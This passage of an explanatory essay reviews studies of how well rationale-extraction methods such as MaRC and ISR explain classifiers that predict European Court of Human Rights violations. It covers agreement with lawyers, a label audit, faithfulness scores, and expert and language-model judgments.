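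A kappa of 0.1 with the lawyers can't establish that the models' reasons are poor, although they might be. The two lawyers had a kappa of only 0.24 with each other, so the models reached between a third and a half of the human figure. The researchers compared the marks word by word and used a threshold to turn the models' attribution scores into marks. Differences in highlighting habits and errors in the attribution method would both lower kappa, even for a model with excellent reasons.

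The lack of change is more informative, because it shows that whatever the classifiers learned from the articles didn't bring the words most important to their predictions any closer to the words the lawyers chose. Part of the gain may also not have come from better use of the facts. Xu and colleagues report a gain of about 3 points on a stricter score, which for each article counts as negatives only the cases where the applicant alleged a breach and the judges found none.

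Even when two people mark exactly the same words, they may have different reasons, and the marked text doesn't show how the evidence leads to the label. The examination and injury models have the same problem.

### Lawyers judge the extracted text

Another approach is to ask a lawyer whether the selected text justifies the result, instead of comparing the selection with passages someone else marked. Namazov and colleagues did this in a January 2026 study that also tested the same selections for faithfulness.

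#### Checking the labels

Namazov and colleagues began by auditing the "no violation" labels in two older datasets. In the 2019 dataset, only 1,143 of 5,263 were correct, and most of the errors came from the inadmissible cases that T.Y.S.S and colleagues had noticed. In the 2021 dataset, 1,005 of 1,045 were correct. Namazov and colleagues criticize both datasets, but by their own count only about 4% of the 2021 labels they audited were wrong.

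They then built a new dataset from HUDOC, with cases up to December 2025. It has 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. They left out inadmissible cases and those where the judges reached opposite conclusions about the same article, a rule that would exclude K.I.'s case. For their experiments, they used all the cases without a violation and an equal number with one. A classifier built on LEGAL-BERT reached an F1 of 0.77.

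#### Two extraction methods

Masked Rationale Creation (MaRC) looks for a short selection of text that preserves the classifier's prediction, favouring connected passages and text whose removal makes the prediction uncertain. This resembles a procedure that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, in which the model first predicts from the full text and then selects passages that lead to the same prediction. Such passages count as support for the decision, not as a complete account of it.

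The other method, Flexible Instance-Specific Rationale Extraction (ISR), scores words in seven ways, one of them random, and tries passages of different lengths. For each case, it keeps the passage whose removal changes the prediction most.

These are the results for both methods and some simpler ones. In every column, higher is better:

| Method | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness | Prediction F1 from selected text |
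|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

MaRC has by far the best normalized scores, but its search optimizes almost exactly what those scores measure. ISR chooses text by the effect of removing it and does well only on comprehensiveness. The random baseline is also surprisingly high. Removing random passages took away 45% of the confidence that the full text adds, which suggests that the classifier is sensitive to damaged text regardless of what the missing words mean.

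Other tests gave different rankings. When the researchers removed each method's top-ranked words and retrained the classifier, ISR did better than MaRC, and attention did best. Predictions made from the selected text alone were also most accurate with attention, although its normalized sufficiency was hardly better than random. It is hard to say from these results which method is most faithful.

#### The experts' verdict

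All ten cases in the human evaluation ended in a finding of a violation. Five were about fair trials and five about private life. Expert A marked the supporting facts, and Expert B judged those marks and both methods' selections without seeing the rest of each case.

In seven of the ten cases, MaRC's selections neither supported a violation nor were enough to infer one, and the same was true of ISR's selections in nine. Expert A's selections were sufficient far more often. The two methods' selections fell short mainly because the extracted text was hard to understand. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, which involved a dispute over a flat in Moscow, ISR returned 25 fragments such as "the neighbours . 11 . on 5", which Expert B called "random words".

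Unreadable fragments can still be faithful. Fourteen of the 25 contain a paragraph number, usually between the last words of one paragraph and the first words of the next. Paragraph numbers had misled the classifiers that T.Y.S.S and colleagues studied. They should matter less in the new dataset, because it excludes the inadmissible cases that made them so informative. They may also appear in the fragments only because ISR favours places where one paragraph ends and another begins. Running the classifier on cases without the numbers would help show whether it relies on them. If it does, Expert B rejected an accurate explanation of a bad classifier.

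The researchers also had three language models, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, judge the same 30 selections in Expert B's place. The highest kappa with Expert B was 0.40, for Llama on whether the text was enough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Gemma's kappa on whether the text supported a violation was −0.23. Showing the models examples of Expert B's verdicts helped Gemma but made Llama slightly worse. All three models are at least two years old, so newer ones might do better, but 30 selections would be too few to show it convincingly.

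#### Ten cases and many fragments

Ten cases are also too few to compare the two methods. The 95% confidence interval for MaRC's failure rate runs from about 35% to 93%, so the difference between its seven failures and ISR's nine could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that ISR's selections usually fail, because the interval for its failure rate starts at about 56%.

Expert B doesn't seem to have been unusually strict. In a pilot with an earlier version of the study, several experts judged individual fragments from five other cases. By majority vote, only 13 of 159 fragments from MaRC and 8 of 170 from ISR supported a violation. The experts agreed reasonably well, with an alpha of 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR.

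A bigger problem is that Expert A and MaRC selected text in different units. Expert A chose 91 whole paragraphs or long passages, with an average of 44 tokens. MaRC selected more text overall, 5,183 tokens compared with 3,959, but split it into 168 pieces. The results therefore don't show whether the methods found the wrong parts of the case or found the right parts and cut them up badly. A fragment such as "broken ribs and" would mean little to Expert B, but the whole of paragraph 7 of the torture case would probably persuade her.

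The researchers could test this by expanding every fragment to its full paragraph and asking Expert B again. If Expert B then found most of the selections convincing, the methods had been selecting from the right parts of the text. But some of the improvement would come from words that the classifier may have ignored, so the classifier could still be reacting only to "medical examination" even when the full paragraph is convincing.
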